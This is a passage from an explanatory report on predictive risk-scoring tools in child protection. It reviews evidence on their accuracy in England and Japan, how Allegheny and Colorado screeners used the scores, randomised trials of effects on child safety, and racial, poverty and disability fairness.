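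The example also shows that the English models predicted better than chance, since 40 percent of the flagged children in it are at risk, compared with 5 percent of all the children. A random ranking would have an average precision close to the share of children with the outcome, which was between 0.02 and 0.17 in these trials, so a model could do much better than chance and still fall far short of 0.65. The researchers criticise the models mainly for the children they missed, because a social worker might take the absence of a flag as a reason to drop a valid concern.

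The Association of Directors of Children's Services replied that the study had not examined whether such models could ever work. The association thought further research could be worthwhile if it helped councils to support families earlier. That is a fair reading of a study that tested 2020 methods in four councils. Sanders told Community Care that anyone who says predictive analytics works should now publish how effective their models are.

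### Japan's tool for temporary custody decisions

Japan postponed the launch of its national tool after testing it. The tool was meant to help child guidance centres, the local child protection offices, decide whether to take a child into temporary custody, usually for up to two months. Kishimoto and Kudo (2025), in *A look back at media coverage of AI for child abuse assessment*, report that the government spent about 1 billion yen on the project from 2021 and trained the model on about 5,000 abuse records. Staff entered 91 items about the child's injuries, the parents' attitude and other matters, and the software gave scores from 0 to 100 for the need for custody and the risk of further abuse.

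In September and October 2024, centres run by ten local authorities entered 100 past cases into the tool, and senior staff judged whether each score was reasonable. The results appear in Nomura Research Institute's *児童相談所業務におけるデジタル技術の利活用の在り方に関する調査研究事業* (2025), a study of digital technology in the centres' work.

| Staff's view of the score | Need for custody | Risk of further abuse |
|---|---|---|
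| Reasonable | 37 | 49 |
| Too low | 41 | 36 |
| Too high | 13 | 7 |
| Range too wide to use | 8 | 3 |
| Could not judge | 1 | 5 |

The test measured how often experienced managers disagreed with the score. It did not follow the children to see who suffered further harm, so it could not show whether the managers' judgements or the scores were more accurate. The 100 cases were also not a random sample of the centres' work, because the centres chose them to cover different types of abuse and custody decisions. News reports nevertheless presented the results as an error rate. Sakamaki (2025), for example, wrote in *Japan postpones deploying AI tool to detect child abuse* that the tool was incorrect in about 60 percent of cases.

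The managers explained that the form used the same bruising box for a minor scratch and for a mixture of old and new bruises. It had no suitable item for some cases of weight loss from severe neglect, for a child's fear of a parent, or for a grandparent who could take the child in, so the model could not take these facts into account. Nomura Research Institute concluded that more training data or a better algorithm was unlikely to make the tool accurate enough while it relied on this form. Adding more items would have made the form slower to complete during an emergency.

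The expert panel had set three conditions for national use: reasonably accurate scores, no low scores for high-risk cases, and a workload that staff could manage in an urgent meeting. The tool largely met the third condition and failed the first two. The government then turned to software that transcribes and summarises interviews. Kishimoto and Kudo report that the government still hopes to build a tool later that learns from written notes. In January 2026, the Children and Families Agency's *Notice of Procurement* (2026) invited bids for work that included putting national AI tools for the centres on the government's cloud.

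### Are some outcomes too hard to predict?

The Japanese form left out important facts, but more detailed data do not always make predictions accurate. In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 research teams tried to predict six outcomes for American children and their families, using almost 13,000 pieces of information from a long-running study. None predicted them well, according to Rights for Children, and the most complex methods did no better than much simpler ones. The What Works researchers cited the contest to support their own conclusion that outcomes in children's social care are very hard to predict.

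The contest gives reason to doubt that a newer algorithm will fix a weak model. Allegheny's developers also found that elaborate methods performed about as well as a simple regression. But the contest does not set a limit on how accurate child protection scores can be. Removal within two years is easier to predict than how a child's life will turn out, because removal is an official decision and the scores predict it largely from records of earlier official decisions.

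*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) examined a later decision, whether children return to their parents. The researchers worked with an agency in the American Midwest that helps parents get their children back, and used its records on 277 families. Caseworkers and parents there fill in two standard questionnaires about parenting and family life. The researchers trained 14 models to predict which children would return, using the questionnaire scores, topics drawn from caseworkers' notes, or both. The models that needed questionnaire scores covered fewer families.

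The best model that used only questionnaire scores was right in 86.4 percent of cases, but it identified only 16.7 percent of the children who did not return home. More than 80 percent of the children did return, so a model could look accurate by predicting a return for nearly everyone. Another model predicted a return for every family and was also right in 86.4 percent of cases. The best model that used only the notes was right in 70.2 percent of cases, but it identified 35.7 percent of the children who did not return.

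The percentages are based on very small numbers. The published rates imply that the questionnaire model's test group contained 44 families, of whom six did not get their children back, and that the model identified one of the six. The notes model identified five out of 14. Moon and colleagues conclude that researchers should move away from prediction and use case notes to study how the system works. Their results are a good reason to doubt that these two questionnaires can predict reunification, but they are weak evidence about screening models such as Allegheny's, which use different records to predict a different event and are trained on tens of thousands of cases.

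### The comparison with human judgement

Supporters of predictive models reply that the models should be compared with the decisions staff would make without them, not with perfection, because an agency has to decide which calls to investigate either way. By that standard, a model that missed a quarter of the children at risk would be an improvement if screeners alone would have missed half. FREOPP, an American think tank, lists more consistent hotline decisions among the possible benefits of predictive tools.

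The reply is sound in principle, but there is little evidence on how accurately workers judge risk without a score. Moon and colleagues cite research in which caseworkers gave very different risk ratings to the same case, depending on their age, experience, stress and personal biases. When two workers disagree about a case, at least one of them must be wrong, so this is evidence of human error, but it doesn't show how many children at risk an agency's staff miss. A model always gives the same score to the same data, but it can be consistently wrong. None of the tests described above had workers rank the same children as the model without seeing a score, then checked both rankings against what happened to the children. The Japanese test came closest, but it measured accuracy against managers' judgement.

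Such a comparison is difficult because a screener must decide whether a new allegation meets the state's definition of abuse or neglect, which the score does not measure. The model in the *Better Together?* trial draws most of its predictive power from a household's past contact with child protection, so a child with a long history would probably receive a high score even if the new allegation did not meet that definition. A screener who closed that call would be following the law, yet a test that counted only later removals might record the decision as a mistake.

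The comparison is easier where no one judges each family individually. *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services* (Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for Hello Baby, an Allegheny County programme that offers support to families with new babies. Intensive home-visiting programmes usually select families by simple criteria, but maltreatment is uncommon even among the families who qualify, so a programme has to serve many families to prevent a few cases. A model only has to select families better than a short list of eligibility rules does, and researchers can test this by applying both to the same past records.

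## Do workers follow the scores, and are children safer?

A risk score can change an agency's decisions without making any child safer, so researchers have studied both how workers respond to the scores and what happens to the children afterwards.

### When Allegheny's tool showed the wrong score

Between August 2016 and December 2017, a software fault made the Allegheny tool display some wrong scores. Certain database queries returned zero for families who did have a record, so the model calculated their scores with part of their history missing. Most scores were still right or nearly right, but enough were wrong to allow a comparison. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compares the score each screener saw with the score the screener should have seen. It covers 11,802 referrals, excluding calls that the county had to investigate and families already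 under investigation.

The tool changed which referrals screeners investigated but not the overall share, which was about 45 percent both before and after its introduction. Among referrals whose correct score called for a mandatory screen-in, the share investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent. Screeners still investigated only 66 percent of the referrals that the software marked as mandatory, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to close one.

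The share of referrals investigated fell to 57 percent when the mandatory flag was a mistake. Screeners were better at catching scores that were too low. Among referrals with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher and about 30 percent of the rest. After investigation, the agency opened a case for more than half of the underestimated referrals, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the screeners had good reason to look further.

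This is encouraging, but the fault created an unusual kind of error. Screeners could still look up the family's full history in the county's database, so they could notice that a family with years of agency contact had an oddly low score, or reach the right decision without thinking much about the score. The study does not test what happens when the records are complete and the model still misjudges the family. Allegheny's screeners had also learned the job before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

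Wrong flags still affected families, because screeners investigated more than half of the referrals that the software flagged by mistake. Some of those families would have been investigated anyway, but the study cannot show how many because no one saw the same referrals without the flag.

### What workers say about the scores

Anna Kawakami and colleagues interviewed and observed Allegheny's call screeners for a 2022 paper, *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*. The screeners knew little about how the model weighed its data, and built their own theories from the scores they saw. How far they relied on a score depended on what else they knew about the case, what they believed the tool was good at, and pressure from the organisation. The screeners also saw a mismatch between the model, which predicts outcomes over two years, and their own decisions, which were often about a child's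 immediate safety.

Interviews can uncover reasons that no database records, but people don't always describe their own behaviour accurately. Allegheny County's *Evaluation Findings on the Use of Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* discusses gaps between the perceived and actual effects of these tools. Recordings of real meetings avoid part of this problem.

Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, analysed transcripts of 41 screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado. The meetings covered 207 referrals and took place soon after the county introduced a tool much like Allegheny's. The county randomly chose which teams could see the score. Those teams discussed the referral first, then looked up the score and made a final decision.

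When the score matched their own judgment, workers noted this and moved on. They found scores in the middle of the scale little use, and one worker called a 12 "a very neutral number". The screen also showed the share of children placed outside the home at each score, which would have helped them interpret a 12, but the teams discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

When a score contradicted their judgment, workers usually blamed the model, arguing that it relied too heavily on old history, gave too much weight to matters such as a parent's drinking, or lacked context such as a custody arrangement. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the earlier concerns were in the past and the agency had already investigated them. Some of these criticisms were sound, since the model did not use the current allegation. Others were guesses, such as the assumption that the model counted parents'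 criminal records, which it did not. Some workers admitted that they had not read the training materials.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score, both towards looking into the case. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details, but reconsidered after seeing a score of 16. In the other, the child already had an open referral, and a score of 20 prompted the team to alert the colleagues handling it to a new allegation of sexual abuse. Across the referrals, the researchers found no significant association between the score and the decision. Teams saw scores for only some of the 207 referrals, so the rate of changed decisions is higher than two in 207, but still low. The workers also knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was new.

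### Before and after the tool in Allegheny

Allegheny County commissioned two Stanford University researchers to find out whether decisions had improved after it introduced the tool. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) compared about 31,000 children referred for general protective services before the tool's introduction, between January 2015 and July 2016, with about 34,000 referred afterwards, between December 2016 and May 2018.

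| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Investigated children whom the agency then helped or whose case it reopened, or who had a new referral within 60 days | 42.9% | 46.6% |
| Screened-out children with no new referral within 60 days | 85.0% | 84.3% |
| All referred children whom the county investigated | 48.2% | 46.2% |

The evaluators treated the first row as the accuracy of decisions to investigate and the second as that of decisions to close. They estimated that screeners correctly investigated about 24 more children a month and wrongly closed referrals for about 11 more, although chance could explain the second figure. Accuracy in the first row rose by about ten percentage points when the tool arrived, then fell by about half a point a month. They also found no significant change in how consistent screeners were with one another, but could compare only 11 of them.

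Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince concluded that the tool had a "modest positive effect" on some screening outcomes. Allegheny County's press release, *Impact Evaluation on Allegheny Family Screening Tool Released* (2019), presented better accuracy in choosing which referrals to investigate as a key finding and did not call the improvement modest in that summary.

A before-and-after comparison can show that something changed when a tool arrived, but not that the tool caused it, because other changes may have happened at the same time. In Allegheny, screeners also took on a larger role in recommending decisions, and the county stopped requiring a preliminary home visit simply because a family had a child aged four to six. The evaluators used statistical models to adjust for the mix of families and for earlier trends, but no adjustment can fully remove the effect of a policy that began alongside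 the tool. They also measured agency decisions and new phone calls, which are not the same as harm to a child.

In a follow-up study, *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, which the county released in 2024, Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023) examined about 20,000 children referred under the tool's second version between October 2019 and March 2021. They compared these children with the same group from before the tool was introduced. The probability of an investigation rose by about two percentage points, mostly because screeners investigated many more families under the high-risk protocol. Among investigated children, the risk of removal within 180 days fell by 2.7 percentage points and the risk of a new referral by 1.2 points.

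The evaluators also tracked abuse reports, which the county must investigate whatever the score. A change that affected the whole agency should appear in both groups. Removals following abuse reports fell by 1.5 points, but new referrals did not fall significantly. The tool may therefore account for some of the improvement in the other group.

The drop in removals is still hard to interpret. Screeners were sending investigators more high-risk children, yet the share of investigated children for whom the agency opened cases fell by eight percentage points. The agency also opened fewer cases after abuse reports, which suggests a wider change in policy. Fewer removals could mean children were safer, or that the agency had become less willing to intervene. The later period also included the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince warn that they cannot fully separate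 the tool's effects from those of other policy changes, or easily tell what would have happened without the pandemic.

### A randomised trial in Colorado

Random assignment solves much of this problem, because a pandemic or a new policy affects both groups alike. *Better Together?*, by Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills, reports a randomized trial in a large, unnamed Colorado county. Between November 2020 and March 2022, the trial assigned 4,681 children, by household, to a group with scores available to workers or a group without. Children who were referred again stayed in the same group. Teams of about five workers discussed each referral and, when a score was available, could choose whether to look at it. Their notes show that they looked in at least 73 percent of those cases.

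Grimon and Mills measured harm with hospital records from across the state, a major strength because the child protection agency does not create them. They chose six kinds of hospital visit that other research had linked to maltreatment, and counted visits starting 30 days after the referral. A visit can count in more than one row of the table.

| Hospital visits per 100 children | Without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
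|---|---|---|---|
| High-priority admissions | 54.3 | −6.9 (−13%) | 0.112 |
| Injuries | 16.6 | −3.4 (−21%) | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visits | 13.7 | −1.6 (−12%) | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 7.9 | −3.4 (−44%) | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −0.5 (−34%) | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 1.2 | −0.2 (−16%) | 0.585 |

All six kinds of visit became less common, but none of the six declines had a p-value below 0.05, the usual standard. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect. An index that combines the six fell by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. For comparison, children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher on the index than those who did not.

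The trial is the strongest evidence so far that a score can make children safer, but it is not conclusive. The effect on the index is only just statistically significant, and although the researchers named the index's six components in advance, they did not specify how to combine them. The most striking result, a 60 percent fall in the share of children with extremely high harm, amounts to about 20 children and was also not part of the original plan. The trial found no significant effect on removals or new referrals, and it was too small to detect even a fairly large effect on removals. The tool's developers also supplied the scores and the random assignments, and they lead the research programme that includes the study.

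*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a newer trial, covering 4,752 child referrals over 14 months in Northampton County. Supervisors there used the score when deciding which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score led to more foster care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and to fewer later referrals. There was no evidence that it widened racial disparities. The fall in referrals is weaker evidence of safety than a fall in injuries would be. Children in foster care no longer live with the parents a caller might report, so more placements could reduce referrals even if the score did not improve anyone's judgement.

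Other studies have found small or uncertain effects. Douglas County ran its own randomised trial, but the pandemic disrupted it, and according to Grimon and Mills it was too small to detect effects on children's later outcomes. *Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact* (Eiermann, 2024) compared 121 counties in eight states. Where agencies adopted predictive models for use during investigations, the number of investigated children with confirmed maltreatment fell by about 1 percent, mainly among children at relatively low risk. The fall could reflect fewer mistaken findings as easily as less maltreatment.

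### How a score could help workers who do not follow it

The Colorado result is puzzling because the teams investigated about 30 percent of referrals with or without the tool, and a high-scoring child was about as likely to be visited as before. If the score made children safer, it must have done so in some way other than prompting more visits to high-scoring children.

Grimon and Mills found that teams with the score investigated different children, even though the number investigated and the pattern of their scores barely changed. Children whose referrals the teams closed went on to have less harm on the hospital index when the score was available, but the difference was only marginally significant. Among children the teams investigated, the share in whom the agency discovered an injury rose from 6 to about 11 percent.

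Suppose, for example, that two children both score 18. An investigator visited the first child last month, and the new call repeats an old complaint. The second has a similar history, but a new adult has just moved into the home. If a team stops visiting the first child and visits the second instead, it has made a better choice, but a comparison of scores with decisions would show no change.

Grimon and Mills think the score helped mainly because it summed up a family's history in one number, which saved the team effort and left more time to consider what the current call added. When the score was available, the notes that teams wrote during discussions were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to contain words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". The reduction in harm was concentrated in complicated referrals, such as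 those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. These findings fit the explanation, but the wording of the notes is only indirect evidence of how the teams were thinking.

They also suggest that workers considered whether a visit would help, which a risk score does not measure. About 30 percent of the children with the highest score had already been investigated in the previous year, and another investigation might have achieved little.

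Grimon and Mills cannot rule out that the number itself mattered little and that seeing any score reminded teams to think about the family's history. In 11 percent of the cases assigned to the tool, workers tried to see the score but it was temporarily unavailable, and those children did no better than the control group. This makes it less likely that trying to check the score was enough to help children, but it does not show whether the particular number mattered.

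The order of the discussion may explain why Douglas County's transcripts show the score having so little effect. Its teams reached a view before they looked up the score, so the score could only confirm or challenge a decision they had already made. In the Colorado trial, the team heard the allegation and looked at the score before deliberating, so the score could influence what they talked about. No study has tested this difference directly, and the counties differ in other ways, but an agency could easily vary the order and compare the results.

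Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. They made assumptions that favoured the algorithm, for example that no child would suffer if it cancelled an investigation that workers had ordered. Workers who had the score still did slightly better under realistic assumptions. The estimate therefore gives no reason to replace them with the algorithm, though the difference was too small to rule out chance.

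A narrower rule, requiring an investigation whenever a child scores 20, might have helped before the tool arrived. When workers did not have the score, the children scoring 20 whose referrals they closed later suffered harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. When workers had the score, the figure was only 0.1. Workers with the score seem to have found most of the children such a rule would have caught, without having to investigate every child who scored 20.

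### How much protection human review gives

These studies give little support to the fear that workers will approve whatever the software recommends. Allegheny's screeners closed about a third of the referrals that the tool marked for mandatory investigation, and Douglas County's teams almost never changed their minds because of a score.

But a worker who can make an independent decision may still be unable to check the score. That requires knowing which records produced it and whether they were correct. Workers in Douglas County had to guess, and some guessed wrong. Allegheny's screeners worked around many wrong scores, but apparently without discovering the fault that caused them. De-Arteaga and colleagues think an explanation of each score might have exposed the fault. They also warn that workers might have trusted the explanation and stopped looking at the original records, which would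 have made it harder to catch a score that was too low.

Human review also seems to protect families less well when a score is too high. Allegheny's screeners responded strongly to cases that the tool had underestimated but did not respond as clearly to overestimates, except among the highest scores. Both changed decisions in Douglas County led to more scrutiny of a family. Workers may have good reason to be cautious, because a child can die after a referral is closed. One Douglas County team worried that the score would lead a supervisor to reverse its decision to close a referral. A parent whose family gets an unnecessary visit therefore cannot assume that a worker would have spotted the error.

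Investigations increased greatly under Allegheny's high-risk protocol, which suggests that a default can influence decisions even when supervisors can override it. The study of wrong scores predates the county's low-risk protocol, so it cannot show whether screeners would catch a dangerous case that the software had recommended closing.

The practical value of human involvement depends on working conditions, whatever legal weight an agency gives it. The screeners who coped best with wrong scores had access to the original records and experience of deciding without a tool. The Colorado teams had several colleagues in the room and information about the current call that the model lacked. A new worker alone with a long queue of calls would have fewer ways to notice a mistake. Agencies could measure the value of human involvement by recording how often workers override high and low scores and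 following up what happened to the children in each group.

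## Do the scores disadvantage Black, poor or disabled families?

Allegheny's screeners often depart from the score. If the county had followed the first version of its tool without human judgement, it would have investigated Black children at a much higher rate than white children. But the racial gap in screeners' actual decisions narrowed after the county introduced the tool, though estimates of the change differ. Researchers know much less about how the scores affect poor families and parents with disabilities.

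### How a gap arises when race is not an input

The racial disparity begins with referrals, before anyone calculates a score. Only 13.5 percent of Allegheny County's population is Black, but about half of its referrals involve a Black child, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. They cite studies suggesting that doctors may be more likely to report possible abuse if the child is Black and to miss it if the child is white. An unjustified referral can then raise a family's score the next time someone reports them, because the model counts recent referrals.

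Black families in the United States are more likely to be poor, so the extra records that public services create about poor families partly indicate race. Removing race from the model does not remove that information. Similarly, excluding indigenous status from the Latin American alert system did not prevent a difference between indigenous and non-indigenous people.

The model learns to predict removals from past removals, so discrimination in those decisions can carry over into its scores. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55 percent more likely to lead to foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. Call screeners accounted for at most 19 percent of that difference, and the rest arose elsewhere in the process.

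Some of the gap in scores may reflect real differences in hardship. Poverty is strongly associated with maltreatment, and recent research suggests it is one of the causes. In several studies that Rittenhouse and colleagues cite, racial gaps in referrals and foster care shrank or reversed once researchers accounted for income. A higher average score for Black children could therefore come from greater need, unequal treatment or both.

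### Fairness measures that conflict

Computer scientists have proposed dozens of definitions of a fair model. Statistical parity requires the model to flag the same share of each group. Equalised odds requires it to flag the same share of the children in each group who have the predicted event, and to wrongly flag the same share of those who do not. Predictive parity requires flags to be correct equally often in each group.

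A model usually cannot meet all three if the groups have different recorded rates of the event. In the invented example below, each group has 1,000 children, and the authorities later remove 200 children in group X and 100 in group Y. The last three columns each show what happens to group Y if the developers match it to group X on one measure.

| | Group X | Group Y: equalised odds | Group Y: statistical parity | Group Y: predictive parity |
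|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children flagged | 200 | 150 | 200 | 75 |
| Flagged and later removed | 120 | 60 | 68 | 45 |
| Flagged but not removed | 80 | 90 | 132 | 30 |
| Detection rate | 60% | 60% | 68% | 45% |
| Wrong flags among children not removed | 10% | 10% | 15% | 3% |
| Precision | 60% | 40% | 34% | 60% |

With equalised odds, a flag is right 60 percent of the time in group X but only 40 percent of the time in group Y. Matching the precision means missing more than half of the children in group Y whom the authorities later remove. The conflict follows from the formula for precision, where *d* is the detection rate, *f* is the rate of wrong flags and *r* is the share of the group with the event:

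precision = *dr* / (*dr* + *f*(1 − *r*))

If *d* and *f* are the same in both groups but *r* differs, precision must differ too, unless the model makes no wrong flags.

Equalised odds and predictive parity also depend on the recorded outcome being right. Suppose 50 of the 200 removals in group X happened only because officials watched those families more closely. A model that predicted those removals would look more accurate, although the children were in no greater danger. Statistical parity avoids this problem because it does not use outcomes, but it would require flagging both groups at the same rate even if children in one group faced more danger.

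### Allegheny's algorithm with and without its screeners

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compares screeners' decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with what would have happened if the county had followed the tool alone. In that scenario, the county would have investigated every child with a score of 15 or more and closed the rest. The paper uses 15 as the cutoff because the tool labelled scores of 15 or more "high risk", and because the county would have investigated about as many children as it did when screeners decided.

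In April 2022 the county told the researchers that its own analysts used different data and different rules for excluding cases. For example, the original data sometimes listed one child under several identities. The researchers reran their calculations within days of receiving the new files, and *Extended Analysis* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) contains both sets of results.

| | First analysis | County's revised data |
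|---|---|---|
| Records of children referred after the tool's introduction | 51,750 | 35,697 |
| Investigated if the county followed the tool alone | 71.0% of Black children, 51.0% of white children | 67.9% and 50.0% |
| Investigated by screeners who had the tool | 61.8% and 52.8% | 50.2% and 43.1% |
| Investigated by screeners before the tool | 52.5% and 41.2% | 50.5% and 42.7% |
| Accuracy of the tool alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
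| Accuracy of screeners who had the tool | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The revised data still support the main finding that the gap between Black and white children was smaller when screeners made the decisions (7.1 percentage points) than it would have been under the tool alone (17.9 points). They do not support the claim that the tool was more accurate, and Stapleton and colleagues no longer draw a conclusion about which was better. This matters because the county had argued, in a statement that Cheng and colleagues quote, that not using the tool "might be unethical because of its accuracy".

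The revised data also removed most of the apparent improvement since the tool's introduction. The gap in screeners' decisions fell from 11.3 to 9 points in the first analysis, but only from 7.8 to 7.1 in the second. The share of Black children whom screeners investigated hardly changed. This is consistent with Logan Stapleton's comment in a news story published by the Pulitzer Center: "It's not decreasing the impact among Black families."

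Rittenhouse and colleagues object that the comparison is "purely theoretical", because the county never meant the tool to work without people. The size of the gap also depends on the imagined rule. In the first analysis, a cut-off of 15 produced the second-largest gap of any cut-off from 10 upwards, although screeners' decisions were more equal than the tool's at all of those cut-offs. In the revised data, the county would have investigated 58 percent of all children under the rule, while screeners investigated about 47 percent of the Black and white children. The comparison is still a useful warning of what could happen if an understaffed agency began following the scores automatically.

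Screeners did not narrow the gap simply by closing more referrals about Black families. In the first analysis, they went against the imagined rule in both directions:

| Share of all children in each group | Black children | White children |
|---|---|---|
| Rule would investigate, screeners closed | 22.3% | 17.6% |
| Rule would close, screeners investigated | 13.1% | about 19% |

The last figure comes from the published totals. The paper's text gives 29.5 percent, but that appears to be the share of white children whose referrals both the rule and the screeners would close.

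The researchers observed and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors in July 2021 to find out why screeners disagreed with the tool. Nine of the 13 said the tool scored families too high if they had a lot of contact with public services and too low if they had little. In one case, a family that had used public mental health services more than 50 times scored 20. The caseworker wanted to close the referral because the child was already in custody, so investigating the home would achieve little.

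Seven of the 13 said that they did not base decisions on race. Five caseworkers considered it, to allow for bias in who gets reported. One described a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist for five years. The caseworker believed that the dentist had not reported the family because the boy was white. These accounts may plausibly explain the narrower gap, but the interviews took place three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool.

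### Disability, poverty and records that never expire

*The Devil is in the Details* (2023), an American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) study by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, examines how the tool's design affects different families and treats technical choices as policy decisions. According to the ACLU of Florida's summary, the tool could lead the county to investigate a larger share of reports about Black families than of reports about other families, and could label households as higher risk if someone with a disability lived there. The ACLU of Florida attributes such problems to the algorithm itself or to the way screeners see its results.

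Each referral gets the highest score of any child on it. Referrals involving Black children tend to include more children, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Since larger families are more likely to get a high score, this rule probably widens the racial gap compared with, say, showing the average. The rule concerns how scores are presented, so the county could change it without changing the model.

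The ACLU also criticises predictors that a family can never escape. In its own account, the ACLU's research partner, the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, quotes the analysis's conclusion that such families are "forever seen as riskier to their children", and reports that the Justice Department shared the concern about parents with disabilities (HRDAG, 2023). Some of the tool's predictors expire, such as the number of referrals in the past 90 days, but others, such as an earlier stay in foster care, are permanent. A parent who has recovered from a crisis, or who manages a lifelong condition well, cannot change a permanent predictor by being a good parent.

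A difference in scores does not prove that the tool treats disabled parents unfairly. To find out, researchers would need to compare error rates for parents with and without disabilities, and check whether disability led officials to remove children who were safe at home. The studies of screeners' decisions described here do not compare these two groups, so it is unclear whether screeners correct for disability as they seem to for race.

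The evidence on poverty is also mixed. One Allegheny caseworker told Cheng and colleagues that a family on welfare would score higher than a comparable family with private insurance, because the second family's therapy would leave no public record. In a published FAQ that the researchers quote, the county responds that receiving public benefits lowered the score for 45 percent of families, compared with similar families who did not receive them. For the other 55 percent, benefits raised the score or made no difference. The county later dropped benefits records from the model but kept other data linked to poverty.

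*Better Together?*, a trial in one Colorado county, found no evidence that workers investigated children at different rates because of their family's socioeconomic status. This result concerns workers' decisions and does not show whether poor families in the county received higher scores than they should have.

### The racial gap after the tool's introduction

Unlike Cheng and colleagues, Rittenhouse and colleagues examined whether screeners' decisions became more equal once they had the tool. Their study, published in its final form in July 2026, covers 79,725 general protective services referrals between January 2010 and September 2019. Before screeners had the tool, they were about 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a referral involving a Black child than one involving only white children. The gap fell by 3.3 percentage points afterwards.

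Most of the change came from referrals with scores of 18 to 20, where the gap between Black and white families fell by 6 points, or about 65 percent. Many of these referrals came under the rule that made an investigation the default. The overall gap dropped sharply in the year the tool was introduced and then began to widen again, but the improvement among high-scoring referrals lasted. The gap also varied less from one screener to another, and fewer screeners had a very large one.

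A tool with unequal scores can still make decisions more equal. In an invented example, the tool gives high scores to 300 of 1,000 referrals involving Black children and 200 of 1,000 involving white children. Screeners used to investigate 70 percent of the high-scoring referrals involving Black children and 60 percent of those involving white children. Under the new default, they investigate 80 percent of both, and their other decisions stay the same.

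| Referrals investigated | Black children | White children | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before: high scores | 210 | 120 | |
| Before: other scores | 280 | 280 | |
| Before: total | 490 (49%) | 400 (40%) | 9 points |
| After: high scores | 240 | 160 | |
| After: other scores | 280 | 280 | |
| After: total | 520 (52%) | 440 (44%) | 8 points |

The gap narrows even though the county investigates 30 more Black families. Something similar may have happened in Allegheny. Rittenhouse and colleagues consider their results consistent with the tool leading the county to investigate additional referrals at high risk of removal, a disproportionate number of them for white children. Screeners also missed fewer such cases among Black children. If an investigation brings useful help, this change corrects a failure to notice children in danger, especially white children, but it does little for a Black parent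 who regards an investigation as a harm.

The researchers also studied removals within three months of a referral. They used abuse reports, which the county always investigates, to account for other changes in how the agency treated Black and white families. The gap in removals fell by 1.7 percentage points, or almost half, but the estimate was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

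Decisions seem to have become more equal without becoming less accurate. The share of referrals that screeners closed but that were followed by the child's removal within six months fell from 1.5 to 1.2 percent for white children and from 3.0 to 2.7 percent for Black children. The share that led to an investigation but no removal within six months also fell slightly for both groups. Among high-scoring referrals, however, investigations without a removal became more common. These measures use removal as evidence that a child was in danger, so they have the same weakness as the outcome the tool predicts.

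The biggest doubt about the screening result is whether the tool caused it. The researchers know of no other change to screening at the time, but the county's earlier evaluation recorded several, including a larger role for screeners in recommending decisions. Researchers cannot use abuse reports to settle this, because the county investigates all of them. Two of the researchers built the tool and have interests in a data analysis company. The size of the improvement is also uncertain, because it was so small in the revised data that Stapleton and colleagues used.

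Much of the apparent disagreement comes from the studies' different comparisons:

| Study | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stapleton and colleagues | The tool alone and screeners with the tool, 2016–2018 | Gap of 17.9 points for the tool, 7.1 for screeners |
| Stapleton and colleagues | Screeners before and after the tool, 2015–2018, counting children | Gap of 7.8 points before, 7.1 after |
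| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Screeners before and after the tool, 2010–2019, counting referrals | Gap fell by 3.3 points from about 11 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | Removals before and after, allowing for trends in abuse reports | Gap fell by 1.7 points |
| *Better Together?* | Colorado teams with and without the score, assigned at random | Smaller racial gap in investigations of low-scoring children |

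The Colorado study had the advantage of random assignment. The researchers suggest that a low score may have prompted workers to compare a Black child with other low-risk children instead of relying on a stereotype. But Black children made up only 4 percent of children involved with child protection there, according to Rittenhouse and colleagues. Colorado's tool had no default decision like Allegheny's, which may explain why the benefit appeared among low scores in the Colorado county and high scores in Allegheny.

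### What parents and social workers consider fair

Statistics can show which fairness measures a tool meets, but people have to decide which measures matter. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* describes interviews with 12 people about a model built on synthetic data resembling Allegheny's. Eight were social work students, most with some experience of social work, and four were parents. The researchers do not say that any of the parents had been investigated.

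The researchers asked each participant about five characteristics: the child's age and sex, the family's race and use of public assistance, and the alleged perpetrator's sex. Participants supported equal error rates in 66.7 percent of their answers, an equal share of high-risk predictions in 43.3 percent, and leaving the characteristic out of the model in 41.7 percent. They split evenly over whether the model should use race. Some feared this would build in discrimination, while others wanted it done to correct past discrimination.

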